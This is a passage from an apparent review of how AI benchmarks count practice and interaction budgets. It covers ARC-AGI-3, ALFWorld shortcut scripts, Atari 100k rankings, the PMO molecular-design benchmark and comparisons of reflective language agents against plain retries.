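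One agent's experience can also raise another agent's score. In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games with the help of manuals written by GPT-5.6. Gemini's action count leaves out everything GPT-5.6 did to learn what it wrote in them. Sharing manuals is a good idea if the only goal is to solve the games, but the score no longer shows how quickly Gemini learns an unfamiliar game.

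### What models and people already know

A language model may know a benchmark from its training data, even if nobody gives it a manual. *ARC-AGI-3* cites evidence from an earlier test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC's grid puzzles. The model received the puzzles as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. ARC Prize concludes that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC data.

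This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles or descriptions of them. It is weaker evidence that this exposure raised its score, because knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't solve a hidden puzzle. More seriously, a developer may have trained the model on a huge number of similar puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. If it generates millions, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble one in the training data. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it.

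Under Chollet's definition, such practice would count as priors or experience and lower the measured intelligence, but it adds nothing to a count of attempts at the hidden puzzle.

People don't start from zero either, as Lake and colleagues said of Frostbite. Before playing, two of them watched two minutes of expert play on video, which probably showed them most of what the game required but wasn't counted as practice time.

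ARC-AGI-3 is designed to limit this advantage by relying only on what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall, and that some things act with a purpose. The games avoid even conventions such as green for "go". Each game was also meant to differ from the others. Two games were considered too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

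These rules make people and machines more comparable, but they don't account for prior knowledge. A person who presses a key and sees a coloured square appear one cell to the right will assume at once that the square has moved. A learner without that assumption would need more key presses to rule out other explanations, such as one square vanishing and another appearing. The human reference in RHAE therefore measures how quickly people learn when they already have this knowledge. A language model may have picked up similar assumptions from text and code, but nobody can say how many attempts they save.

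### Household chores without looking

An agent can even succeed while ignoring most of the information from its environment. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) demonstrated this with ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A typical task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent receives a description of what it can see and, in a common set-up, a list of available actions.

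Chen and Chen wrote a simple script called Patrol. It counts how often each type of object appears in each place in the training games, then searches those places starting with the most common. At each stop, it checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a fixed procedure for that type of chore. Patrol solved all 134 games in the test set of unseen rooms, in 9.7 steps on average. The benchmark's hand-written expert, which has access to hidden information about the game, solved 90.3%.

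Patrol doesn't need to read the description, because it can find the bowl from the list alone. The list includes taking a bowl from a cabinet only if there is a bowl in that cabinet. A version of Patrol that read only the list also solved every game. When Chen and Chen added false "take" actions to the list at every stop, the list-only version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that read the descriptions still solved every game.

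Counting steps wouldn't expose the problem, because Patrol finishes quickly. Its speed comes from practice and information that a step count leaves out: statistics from the training games and a list that reveals the object's location.

Chen and Chen then tested language models, some of which other researchers had trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. They blanked out the descriptions, added the false actions, or both. In another test, 30% of the agent's attempts to handle an object failed without changing anything. The table shows the share of unseen games each model solved. GiGPO and GRPO are training methods, and 7B and 1.5B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

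| Model | Normal game | No descriptions | False actions in list | Both | Some actions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, not trained on ALFWorld | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B with GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B with GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 52.2% |

The best model solved three quarters of the games even without descriptions. But its success rate fell to 23.9% when neither source of information was reliable, so it used both. The smaller GRPO model depended far more on the descriptions.

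When an action failed, the best model immediately retried it in only 13 of 403 cases, even though the game had reported that nothing happened. It usually detected the failure later, when the next action it needed wasn't available, and this added 7.4 steps per game. Patrol solved only 33.6% of the games in this test, but it solved all of them again after Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat failed actions.

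These tests are limited because each model played each game only once and hadn't encountered false actions or silent failures in training. The models may have struggled because the situation was new to them rather than because they couldn't interpret their surroundings. Chen and Chen propose training a model on such games to separate the two explanations. The finding about Patrol doesn't depend on either limit, and it alone shows that high success in ALFWorld doesn't require an agent to observe much.

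### Hidden tasks, declared practice and matched information

The most common remedy is to keep the test tasks secret. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. Secrecy rules out copying recorded solutions, as long as the games don't leak. ARC Prize accepts a small risk of leaks with the semi-private set, because it has to send those games to the companies whose models it tests.

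Keeping test tasks secret isn't enough if they resemble the public ones. The 134 unseen ALFWorld games were new to Patrol, but objects were in much the same places as in the training games, so statistics from those games still worked. For this reason, ARC Prize deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, with mostly different mechanics. A developer could still train a model on a wide variety of invented games. ARC Prize tries to report only systems that nobody has prepared specially for the benchmark, but it can't inspect the training data of a commercial model.

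Developers could also report the experience that the count leaves out. For PHYRE's DQN this is easy, because they can list its 200 million practice placements next to its AUCCESS score. Developers of language agents can say how many runs they made of each game, whether notes carried over between runs, and whether they had seen the games while building the harness. Lehmann and colleagues likewise insist that a score should come with a description of how its developers obtained it. But nobody knows how to convert a language model's training text into a number of attempts. A page about an old video game might save an agent a hundred attempts at a similar game, or it might not save any.

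Evaluators can also give every agent the same information, or change one source of information at a time. Rodionov partly did this by comparing versions of his agent that had the same model, games and basic coding tools. But the most demanding version also received templates and checking programs, so its results reflect the combined changes. Chen and Chen recommend that benchmarks publish agents' scores alongside the score of a simple script and scores from tests that alter the agents' input.

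Matching the information that people and machines receive is much harder. ARC Prize's human testers saw a coloured picture, while AVO received 4,096 cells as text. Exact coordinates are easy to read from the text, but a person can see a shape in the picture at a glance. Giving both the same text wouldn't make the comparison equal, because people would find it almost unreadable.

Matching can also take away help that an agent would have in real use. Many websites show which buttons a visitor can press and which dates are free. An agent that ignored this information and relied on trial and error would be less useful, so Chen and Chen warn against dismissing agents for using a list of actions when using it is harmless.

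## How fixed budgets changed rankings in Atari games and molecular design

Researchers have used fixed interaction budgets longest in Atari games and molecular design. The usual limit is 100,000 actions per game in Atari and 10,000 evaluated molecules per task in molecular design. In both fields, the ranking of methods has changed several times.

A limit on interaction can change a ranking because some methods learn quickly at first and others catch up later. A ranking can also change because researchers tuned only one method's settings to the budget, or by chance, since most learning methods give different results from run to run. Published rankings often reflect a mix of these causes, although a few experiments separate them.

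### Two hours of Atari

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) gave its agent 102,400 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Later studies round this to 100,000 and call the benchmark Atari 100k. Each action lasts four frames, so the budget is about 400,000 frames, or two hours of play. The older standard for Atari agents is 200 million frames, 500 times as much.

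Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

$$\frac{\text{agent's points} - \text{random player's points}}{\text{human's points} - \text{random player's points}}$$

On the normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. In Alien, for example, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) lists 185 points for random play and 7,128 for the human, so an agent with 1,092 points has a normalized score of 0.13. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human player could get used to each game under the same limit as the agents.

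Combining 26 such scores into one number is harder. An agent that scores 0.1 on 25 games and 7 on the last has a mean of 0.37, most of it from one game. Its median of 0.1 describes it better, but an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median.

### SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow

Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, is model-based, meaning it learns to predict how the game will respond to its actions. It alternated between playing the real game and practising in a simulation built from those predictions, where it took about 15 million steps. Only steps in the real game counted towards the budget.

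The main rival was Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to the DQN. Rainbow has no such predictive model and instead learns repeatedly from stored records of what happened after each action, a technique called experience replay. SimPLe seemed much more sample-efficient than Rainbow. On the game Freeway, the apparent difference was tenfold, according to *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020).

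Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, suspected that the comparison was unfair to Rainbow. Suppose that an agent had a perfect model and used it only to ask what happens after actions it had already taken. The answers would be exactly the records in Rainbow's memory. An imperfect model used in much the same way shouldn't do better, so they expected Rainbow to match SimPLe if its settings suited the budget. They changed three of them:

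| Setting | Usual Rainbow | Retuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Actions between updates | 4 | 1 |
| Steps of reward used in each estimate | 3 | 20 |

Rainbow's usual settings make sense for 50 million actions, where waiting 20,000 actions before learning makes almost no difference. With only 100,000 actions, that wait wastes a fifth of the budget. The usual Rainbow would make about 20,000 updates within 100,000 actions, while the retuned version makes over 98,000.

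The retuned agent reached SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. Rainbow with its usual settings did much worse on the same budget. The two Rainbow agents differ only in their settings, so the gap between them is due to tuning.

Kaiser and colleagues had also tuned Rainbow. They tried 12 combinations of settings, but only on one game, Pong, and they let each agent play for up to a million actions, ten times the budget of the comparison. They chose the usual values in the table.

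It is less certain that the retuned Rainbow is better than SimPLe. It won on 17 of 26 games, but if the two methods were equally good, Rainbow would still win at least that many about one time in twelve. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* tested another retuned version, OTRainbow, and found no clear winner between it and SimPLe. But SimPLe needed almost four times as many network updates as OTRainbow, even without counting the training of its model, and a full SimPLe run took more than three weeks. The safest conclusion is that SimPLe's large lead disappeared and that Rainbow achieved similar results with far less computation.

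### A hundred runs of each agent

By 2021, several papers had reported better Atari 100k scores for newer agents, mostly from three or five training runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) checked whether so few runs were enough. They trained five agents 100 times each on every game: van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned Rainbow (DER), OTRainbow, and the later agents DrQ, CURL and SPR. They then drew small groups from these runs to estimate how much a published median might have varied by luck.

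Median Atari scores varied a great deal between sets of runs. OTRainbow's published median was higher than DER's, but DER may be the better of the two, judging by a larger set of runs. When Agarwal and colleagues compared separate sets of SPR runs, the medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs in each set. They needed 25 runs to reliably detect a real improvement of 25%, and 100 runs to detect one of 10%.

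The median is also biased when there are few runs. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, while its advantage over DrQ (with standard test settings) was only about 0.08.

CURL's apparent lead over DER came instead from how its developers scored it. Most researchers report an agent's performance at the end of training, but CURL's procedure included taking the highest score from several evaluations. This raises the result even if the agent is no better, just as keeping the better of two runs can in ARC-AGI-3. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it scored far higher than CURL's published result. More runs would not have fixed the comparison, because the two teams had measured different things.

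Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single number. They also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. One game with extreme scores can't dominate this mean, and it varies less between sets of runs than the median does.

### EfficientZero, BBF and the agents of 2026

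Model-based agents took the lead again in 2021 with EfficientZero, whose median score was above the human reference. EfficientZero uses its model to search ahead before each move, whereas SimPLe used its model only to practise on imagined experience. This fits the argument of van Hasselt and colleagues, who had doubted the value of such practice but expected models to help an agent look ahead from its current position. They found that looking ahead this way worked in a small maze.

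BBF reached about human level in 2023 without a model to plan with. It is a distant descendant of Rainbow that uses a much larger network, makes many updates per action and periodically resets part of the network. The second comeback of experience replay, like the first, relied on learning more from each action.

BBF is still a standard opponent. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* combined it with MeanQ, a method that averages the estimates of several networks. These are the average points on two of the games, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets:

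| Agent | Alien | Amidar |
|---|---|---|
| MeanQ | 865 (310) | 113 |
| BBF | 1,092 (93) | 214 (36) |
| Scaled BBF | 1,088 (97) | 257 (47) |
| MeanQ-BBF | 1,205 (221) | 292 (58) |
| Human | 7,128 | 1,720 |

MeanQ-BBF is ahead on both Alien and Amidar. Its lead over BBF on Alien is about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Its lead over BBF on Amidar is more convincing, at about two and a half standard errors, but its lead over the scaled-up BBF on that game is only about one standard error.

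The best agent in the table has a normalized score of about 0.15 on Alien and 0.16 on Amidar. An average at or above human level therefore doesn't mean an agent learns every game as fast as a person. *Mixture-of-World Models*, for example, reports an overall score of 110.4% of the human reference for a single model-based agent that plays all the games, and 114.2% for the researchers' rerun of an earlier agent, STORM.

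Agents' rankings also depend on the game. In *NASDAQ* (2026), an improved Rainbow outscores the model-based agent DreamerV3 on Amidar, 223 to 97, but loses to it on BattleZone, 12,422 to 20,300. Some results are very noisy. For example, SPR averaged 180 points on BankHeist over five runs, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432.

Statistical reporting has improved more than the number of runs has increased. *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives interquartile means, intervals and the estimated probability that its agent would beat each rival on a randomly chosen game, much as Agarwal and colleagues advised. But five runs per game are still common, and reporting intervals does not reduce the uncertainty from so few runs.

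### Longer training needs different settings

A method chosen on the 100,000-action benchmark, which takes little compute, may not do well in much longer training. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) found that the best hyperparameter settings for Atari 100k were mostly no longer the best after 40 million updates, even with the same agent and the same games.

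The two settings that needed the most adjustment were the number of actions between updates, which van Hasselt and colleagues had also changed, and a small constant in the training algorithm. Few people would think of retuning the constant, because it is mainly there to prevent numerical errors. Settings did not carry over well between games, and the ranking of batch sizes (how many stored records the agent learns from at once) sometimes reversed completely from one game to another.

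These experiments compare settings rather than whole methods, so they don't show that a method that wins at 100,000 actions will lose in a longer run. But they do show that a fair test would require retuning every method for the longer run, because continuing the short runs would favour whichever method happened to have settings that suit both lengths.

### Ten thousand molecules

Molecular design offers more direct evidence of the budget's effect, because researchers often report how good the best molecules are at several points in a run. The aim is to find a molecule with some desired property, such as activity against a disease target. An oracle scores each proposed molecule, and it can be a laboratory experiment, a simulation or a quick formula. One oracle call is therefore much like one simulator query.

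Gao, Fu and colleagues (2022) complained in *Sample Efficiency Matters* that many papers did not report how many oracle calls their method had used, although the number varied by orders of magnitude. Their benchmark, Practical Molecular Optimization (PMO), allows every method 10,000 calls on each of 23 tasks. Each oracle is a fast program that scores a molecule from 0 to 1. One estimates how closely the molecule resembles a typical drug, three predict activity against particular targets, and the other 19 come from an older benchmark and reward properties such as similarity to a known drug.

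PMO's main score is the area under a curve that plots the average score of the ten best molecules found so far after each call. A method that finds good molecules early can therefore beat one that ends with slightly better ones. Gao and colleagues run each method five times on each of the 23 tasks, average the scores for each task, and add up the averages.

PMO counts the molecules that the oracle evaluates. Many methods write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES. A badly formed string doesn't describe a molecule, so it presumably doesn't count toward the budget.

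Repeated molecules also seem not to count toward the budget. In *Small Molecule Optimization with Large Language Models*, Guevorguian, Bedrosian and colleagues (2024) report that their optimizer, Mol-E, sometimes reached the highest possible score early on the drug-likeness task and then failed to produce any new molecules. They had to stop these runs and extend the final score to 10,000 calls. If repeats had counted, the runs would have used up the budget on their own.

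Some later studies state similar rules explicitly. *MolWorld* (2026) sends only valid, non-duplicate molecules to the oracle and does not count repeats against the budget. *MolMem* (2026) counts only the valid molecules that its language-model baselines write.

As in PHYRE, such a rule does not penalize methods that often make invalid proposals. This matters for SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. Gao and colleagues found that most methods did no better with SELFIES than with SMILES, and suggest that modern language models rarely make mistakes in SMILES anyway. But the benchmark also gives little credit for avoiding invalid strings if they don't count against the budget.

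### Older methods ahead of newer ones

The two best methods on PMO were several years old. REINVENT, from 2017, trains a neural network to write SMILES strings that the oracle scores highly. Graph GA, from 2019, imitates evolution by combining and mutating good molecules. Both beat newer methods from leading AI conferences, such as MARS (11th) and GFlowNet (16th). Six of the 25 methods did worse than picking molecules at random from a library.

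Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the newer methods had other purposes, such as proposing molecules that a chemist could make. But papers on new methods had rarely compared them with REINVENT or Graph GA, so nobody had noticed that these older methods were ahead.

The table shows how much the ranking depends on speed. Each figure is a sum over the 23 tasks. GP BO is a version of Graph GA that predicts which molecules are worth evaluating. LSTM hill climbing repeatedly retrains a text-generating network on the best molecules it has produced.

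| Method | Ten best molecules after 10,000 calls | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | 16.56 | 14.20 |
| Graph GA | 15.95 | 13.75 |
| REINVENT with SELFIES | 15.89 | 13.47 |
| LSTM hill climbing | 15.88 | 12.2 |
| GP BO | 14.94 | 13.16 |

LSTM hill climbing finishes almost level with Graph GA and well ahead of GP BO, but GP BO has a larger area under the curve than LSTM hill climbing. GP BO must therefore have led for part of the run before LSTM hill climbing overtook it. If the budget had run out during that lead, GP BO would have had the better final quality too. The runs and settings would have been the same, so the budget alone determines which of the two ranks higher.

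REINVENT ranked first with retuned settings, and the tuning probably helped. One setting controls how much weight it gives the oracle's score relative to staying close to the molecules it was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that the best value was much higher than the one in REINVENT's original paper, which they attribute to the limited budget. They also tuned most of the other methods, using two of the 23 tasks, so REINVENT did not have an obvious advantage.

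Chance also contributed to REINVENT's lead. On one task, REINVENT averaged 0.18, while the other leading methods scored zero. The oracle for this task scores a molecule zero unless it contains a particular structure, so a method gets almost no guidance at first. REINVENT's average and standard deviation are what we would expect if one run in five scored about 0.9 and the rest scored zero. That one run would account for 0.18 of REINVENT's total lead of 0.45 over Graph GA.

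REINVENT would still be ahead without this task. Judging by the published standard deviations, its lead is about twice the standard error with or without the task, so it is probably real. GP BO's lead of 0.13 over the fifth-placed method, STONED, is smaller than its standard error, so their order is uncertain.

### Large and repetitive molecules

Thomas, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *Re-evaluating sample efficiency in de novo molecule generation*, examined the molecules that had put REINVENT in first place. On a task where it was particularly far ahead, four of its five runs had produced molecules much heavier and more fat-soluble than those in the training data. Many were large and contained repeated pieces, which makes them poor drug candidates.

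The setting that Gao and colleagues had raised is a likely cause. They had set it to 500, and earlier work had found that 240 was already enough to make REINVENT drift from the kinds of molecules it had learned from. Tuning for a high score within 10,000 calls therefore seems to have made the molecules less realistic, and PMO's score did not penalize this.

Thomas and colleagues kept the same budget and the area under the curve as the metric, but changed which molecules could count among the ten best. One rule excluded molecules whose weight or fat-solubility was more than four standard deviations from the training-data average, or that had too many unfamiliar structural features. Another required the ten molecules to differ clearly from each other.

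Augmented Hill-Climb ranked first when both rules applied. Some of the same researchers had developed this method, which was not in the original benchmark. REINVENT performed surprisingly well under the first rule, apparently because the minority of its molecules that were realistic also scored highly. Graph GA, GP BO and another evolutionary method fell in the ranking.

The ranking changed mainly because the definition of a good molecule became stricter, and partly because a new method was added. Neither the budget nor chance contributed. The new ranking is provisional because Thomas and colleagues did not retune the original methods for the new criteria, and the best version of their own method used a setting they had chosen because they knew it produced sensible molecules.

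The rules may also be unfair to evolutionary methods, which use the training data only as a starting point and need not stay close to it. Six of the tasks have target molecules at the extreme edge of the training data, so a filter based on that data could exclude good answers. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest making the filters part of the oracle or using a larger set of drug-like molecules for comparison.

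### Better optimizers and more information

Scores on PMO have risen a good deal since 2022. This table shows some of the results that Guevorguian and colleagues collected in a 2026 version of their paper. The highest possible total is 23.

| Method | Told what the task is? | Oracle calls left out of the count | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | No | None | 14.20 |
| InVirtuoGen | No | None | 16.68 |
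| InVirtuoGen | No | About 250,000 | 18.99 |
| Mol-E | No | None | 17.50 |
| Mol-E | Yes | None | 20.55 |
| SEISMO | No | None | 10.02 |
| SEISMO | Yes | None | 18.21 |

InVirtuoGen appears twice because one version scores a library of molecules with the oracle before the official run begins. This takes 250,000 calls, 25 times the whole budget. If those calls aren't counted, InVirtuoGen beats the version of Mol-E that is given only the scores, but it loses to that version when it runs without the initial scoring.

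Gao and colleagues counted any data that a method used during a run to train its predictions towards its budget. *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) follows the same principle, and uses 7,500 of its 10,000 calls for training and 2,500 for the molecules that count towards its result.

A description of the task can matter more than extra calls. The original PMO methods received only a number for each molecule. SEISMO, an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, scores 8 points higher when it also gets a description of the goal. *SEISMO* (2026) warns that the tasks and their solutions may be in the model's training data.

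Even the results without a task description are not fully comparable, because Gao and colleagues allowed methods to learn only from a library of about 250,000 molecules, while Mol-E's language models trained on 110 million molecules and their properties. Mol-E's lead over REINVENT may therefore come partly from better search and partly from the additional training data.

### One thousand calls

Ten thousand calls are still far more real experiments than most laboratories could afford, and Gao and colleagues wanted methods that work within hundreds of calls. Many researchers have since reduced the budget. *MolLIBRA* (2026) uses a version called PMO-1K, with 1,000 calls on 22 of the tasks. According to *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design* (2026), methods that write molecules as text consistently rank near the top under strict budgets.

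The smaller budget reverses at least one important result. With 1,000 calls, SEISMO scores 18.16 and the best version of Mol-E scores 16.47. With 10,000, Mol-E leads 20.55 to 18.21. SEISMO stops after 50 molecules, and Guevorguian and colleagues hold its last result constant for the rest of the curve. The comparison therefore shows that SEISMO improves much faster at first, but it doesn't show how well SEISMO would do if it continued past 50 molecules.

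*Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory* (2026) reports every result at both budgets and treats the two budgets as equally important. It takes the figures for 1,000 calls from that point on the curve. This saves computation, but a method tuned for only 1,000 calls might use different settings, just as Rainbow needed different settings for 100,000 actions. The paper uses three runs for the smaller budget and one for the larger, so a change in ranking between them could be partly noise.

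*PMO-Dock* (2026) addresses some of these problems. Its oracle includes a simulation of how well a molecule fits a protein, and methods get 3,000 evaluations to find as many suitable molecules as possible. The benchmark averages results over ten runs and also tests methods on tasks they weren't tuned for.

Isolating the effect of the budget would require tuning each method separately for each budget and repeating every run many times. This is practical for older methods on PMO, where the oracles score a molecule within milliseconds. It is much harder for an agent like SEISMO, because the language model takes far longer to propose a molecule than the oracle takes to score it.

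## How language agents rank when every method gets the same number of trials

Most Atari agents learn by adjusting the weights of a neural network, but a language agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed. After a failure, it writes down what went wrong and reads the note before its next trial. To tell whether the note helped, an experimenter has to know how often the same agent would have succeeded by trying again without it.

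### Notes for the next trial

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method of this kind and one of the agents that Kapoor and colleagues compared with simple retries. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator judges the result, and a language model reads the record of a failed trial and writes a short reflection on it. The environment then resets, and the actor tries again with up to three recent reflections in its prompt.

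In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, walked to the wrong desk and failed. It wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1, and in the next trial it went there first and succeeded.

With reflections, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games over 12 trials. Without them, it stopped improving after about six trials and ended 22 percentage points lower. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues ended the test after four trials because they saw no sign of improvement. Reflection also did not help a weak model, which solved 26% of the HumanEval programming problems with or without it.

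Their result on HotPotQA depends most on the comparison with plain retries. They reported that, without reflections, the agent never solved a question it had failed in the first trial. If so, reflection accounts for every question the agent recovered. But when Bai and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on the same dataset, plain retries recovered 14 of the 64 questions that the agent had failed at first, and retries with reflections recovered 13. The models and settings differed, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but reflection showed no benefit in the newer test.

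### Six trials from the same first failure

Bai and colleagues built VRL-Bench to make this comparison fairly. Each method gets up to six trials per task and stops at its first success. A trial counts even if the agent never sends a valid command.

The baseline is a memory-free retry, in which the same agent attempts the task again without any text from its earlier failures. All methods share one recorded first trial, since none has a failure to learn from yet. Sharing it removes much of the luck from the comparison. If an agent had a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the difference between its success rates on two separate sets of first trials would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

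Besides Reflexion, Bai and colleagues tested two existing methods designed to carry lessons from one task to another. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a sheet of advice after each experience, while ACE only adds to its playbook. In VRL-Bench, both could learn only from failures at the current task, so a poor result here is weak evidence of how well they carry lessons between tasks.

The tests used three inexpensive models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and GLM-4.7-FlashX. Each model was tested on 640 MiniWoB cases (ten from each of 64 families of web-page tasks) and 100 WebShop goals, for a total of 2,220 cases. All trials of a WebShop case have the same goal. Each trial of a MiniWoB case uses a new example of the same kind of task, so an agent can reuse its strategy but can't repeat an earlier answer.

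### Gains that depend on the model

The table gives the share of cases that plain retry solved within six trials and each method's difference from it in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model and environment | Retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, MiniWoB | 87.3% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) | −1.6 (−5.5 to +1.7) | +2.0 (+0.2 to +4.4) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−3.1 to +1.7) | +2.0 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
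| GLM, MiniWoB | 82.5% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) | −3.3 (−6.3 to −0.3) | +0.2 (−1.7 to +2.2) |
| DeepSeek, WebShop | 45.0% | +6.0 (0.0 to +12.0) | +1.0 (−6.0 to +8.0) | +14.0 (+7.0 to +22.0) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39.0% | +16.0 (+8.0 to +25.0) | +6.0 (−2.0 to +14.0) | +11.0 (+2.0 to +20.0) |
| GLM, WebShop | 50.0% | −4.0 (−12.0 to +4.0) | −11.0 (−19.0 to −3.0) | −5.0 (−13.0 to +3.0) |

None of the three methods beats plain retry in all six settings. Reflexion scores 16 points higher than plain retry with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, but lower with GLM in both environments.

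No method has both a clear gain and a clear loss, although the point estimates support Bai and colleagues' conclusion that every method helps in some settings and hurts in others. Reflexion's two losses could be due to chance, and so could both of Dynamic Cheatsheet's gains. If no method made any difference, about one of the 18 comparisons would have an interval that excludes zero by chance. Six do, so some effects are probably real. There is also good evidence that the model matters, because Reflexion's intervals on WebShop for GPT-5.4 nano and GLM don't overlap.

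With GLM on MiniWoB, Reflexion did slightly worse than plain retry. Both had a 62% success rate after the first trial, and after six trials Reflexion reached 81% and plain retry 82.5%. Without the retry baseline, Reflexion would look successful everywhere, and this increase would look like the agent learning from its mistakes.

### Ranking by success, trials and actions

Bai and colleagues also report the censored average number of trials. In five of the six settings, this average ranks retry and the three memory methods in the same order as success within six trials does. The exception is GLM on MiniWoB, where ACE leads retry by 0.2 points on success but averages slightly more trials, 2.41 to retry's 2.40. Adding the retry baseline therefore changed the assessment of these methods far more than adding an efficiency score did.

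Some of this agreement is expected because the censored average depends heavily on which tasks an agent solves, and because all methods share the first trial and can differ only in the other five.

Counting actions instead of trials changes the picture. These are the results for DeepSeek on WebShop, with actions per solved goal calculated from the other figures:

| Method | Solved within six trials | Average trials, censored | Average actions per goal | Actions per solved goal |
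|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 59% | 3.91 | 34.1 | 57.7 |
| Reflexion | 51% | 4.14 | 30.1 | 59.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 46% | 4.40 | 21.2 | 46.1 |
| Retry | 45% | 4.41 | 18.8 | 41.8 |

The agents that succeeded more often also used more actions on average. Agents with memory had longer trials. Reflexion averaged about eight actions per trial and retry five, so Reflexion used more actions overall even though it needed fewer trials. A low average can mean that an agent gave up early, but retry also used the fewest actions per solved goal. On MiniWoB, however, Reflexion used fewer actions than retry with two of the three models.

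The methods had the same number of trials but used different amounts of computation. In the setting shown in the table, Reflexion processed about three times as many tokens as plain retry. In five further trials, plain retry recovered 6 of 61 first-trial failures, while Reflexion recovered 12 and ACE 20. Tripling the number of retries to match Reflexion's token use might have brought plain retry level with Reflexion, but probably not with ACE.

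### Hiding the reflections

A reflection can mislead an agent if it gives the wrong cause for a failure. *Reflexion* acknowledges that its method can get stuck on a poor strategy. *CoMem* (2026) notes that the model that failed also writes the reflections, so they tend to repeat one explanation from trial to trial.

Bai and colleagues tested how much reading its reflections helps an agent by sometimes hiding them. In the main conditions, the agent wrote a reflection after every failure, but before each new trial the software hid all its reflections with a fixed probability of 25, 50 or 75%. The two extremes were ordinary Reflexion, which always shows the reflections, and plain retry. All conditions shared the same first trial.

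| Chance of hiding the reflections | HotPotQA, after five trials | ALFWorld, after six trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always shown) | 49% | 76.1% |
| 25% | 45% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 49% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 46% | 76.1% |
| 100% (plain retry) | 50% | 74.6% |

On HotPotQA, the agent that always saw its reflections led slightly early on but finished slightly behind, as described earlier. Its area under the success curve was still 0.6 points larger, so a score that rewards speed would reverse the final order. This difference is also well within the margin of error.

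Reflections made a bigger early difference on ALFWorld. After three trials, the agent that always saw them had solved 76.1% of the games, compared with 67.2% for plain retry. It solved no more games in its last three trials, while plain retry climbed to 74.6%. Hiding the reflections a quarter of the time gave the best final result, but the only clear difference on ALFWorld is in the average of that agent's success curve, which was 7.1 points above plain retry's, with an interval from 0.9 to 13.3. The experiment doesn't show that 25% is the best setting, and the HotPotQA results don't support it.

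Reflections make agents less likely to repeat failed attempts. On ALFWorld, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in about 11% of later trials when it could see its reflections and 38% when it couldn't. No exact repeat succeeded, but most of the new sequences failed too.

Different conditions also recovered different failures. The best condition recovered 33 of the 58 games the agent had initially failed, while the five together recovered 49. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between using feedback and exploring alternatives. But pooling five conditions gives each game up to 25 further trials instead of five. Five separate runs of plain retry would probably also have recovered more games than one run, but the experiment didn't test this.

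### Planning the remaining trials

Bai and colleagues designed VEX² to manage this trade-off. After each failure, a language model lists several plans, divides the remaining trials among them and recommends one for the next trial.

In one WebShop example, the agent had bought the wrong foundation in the right shade. With five trials left, VEX² assigned three to looking for a different product, two to checking the current product's options and none to repeating the purchase. The agent then succeeded on its second trial. With Reflexion, it tried another product without choosing the shade, went back to the original one and bought it four more times.

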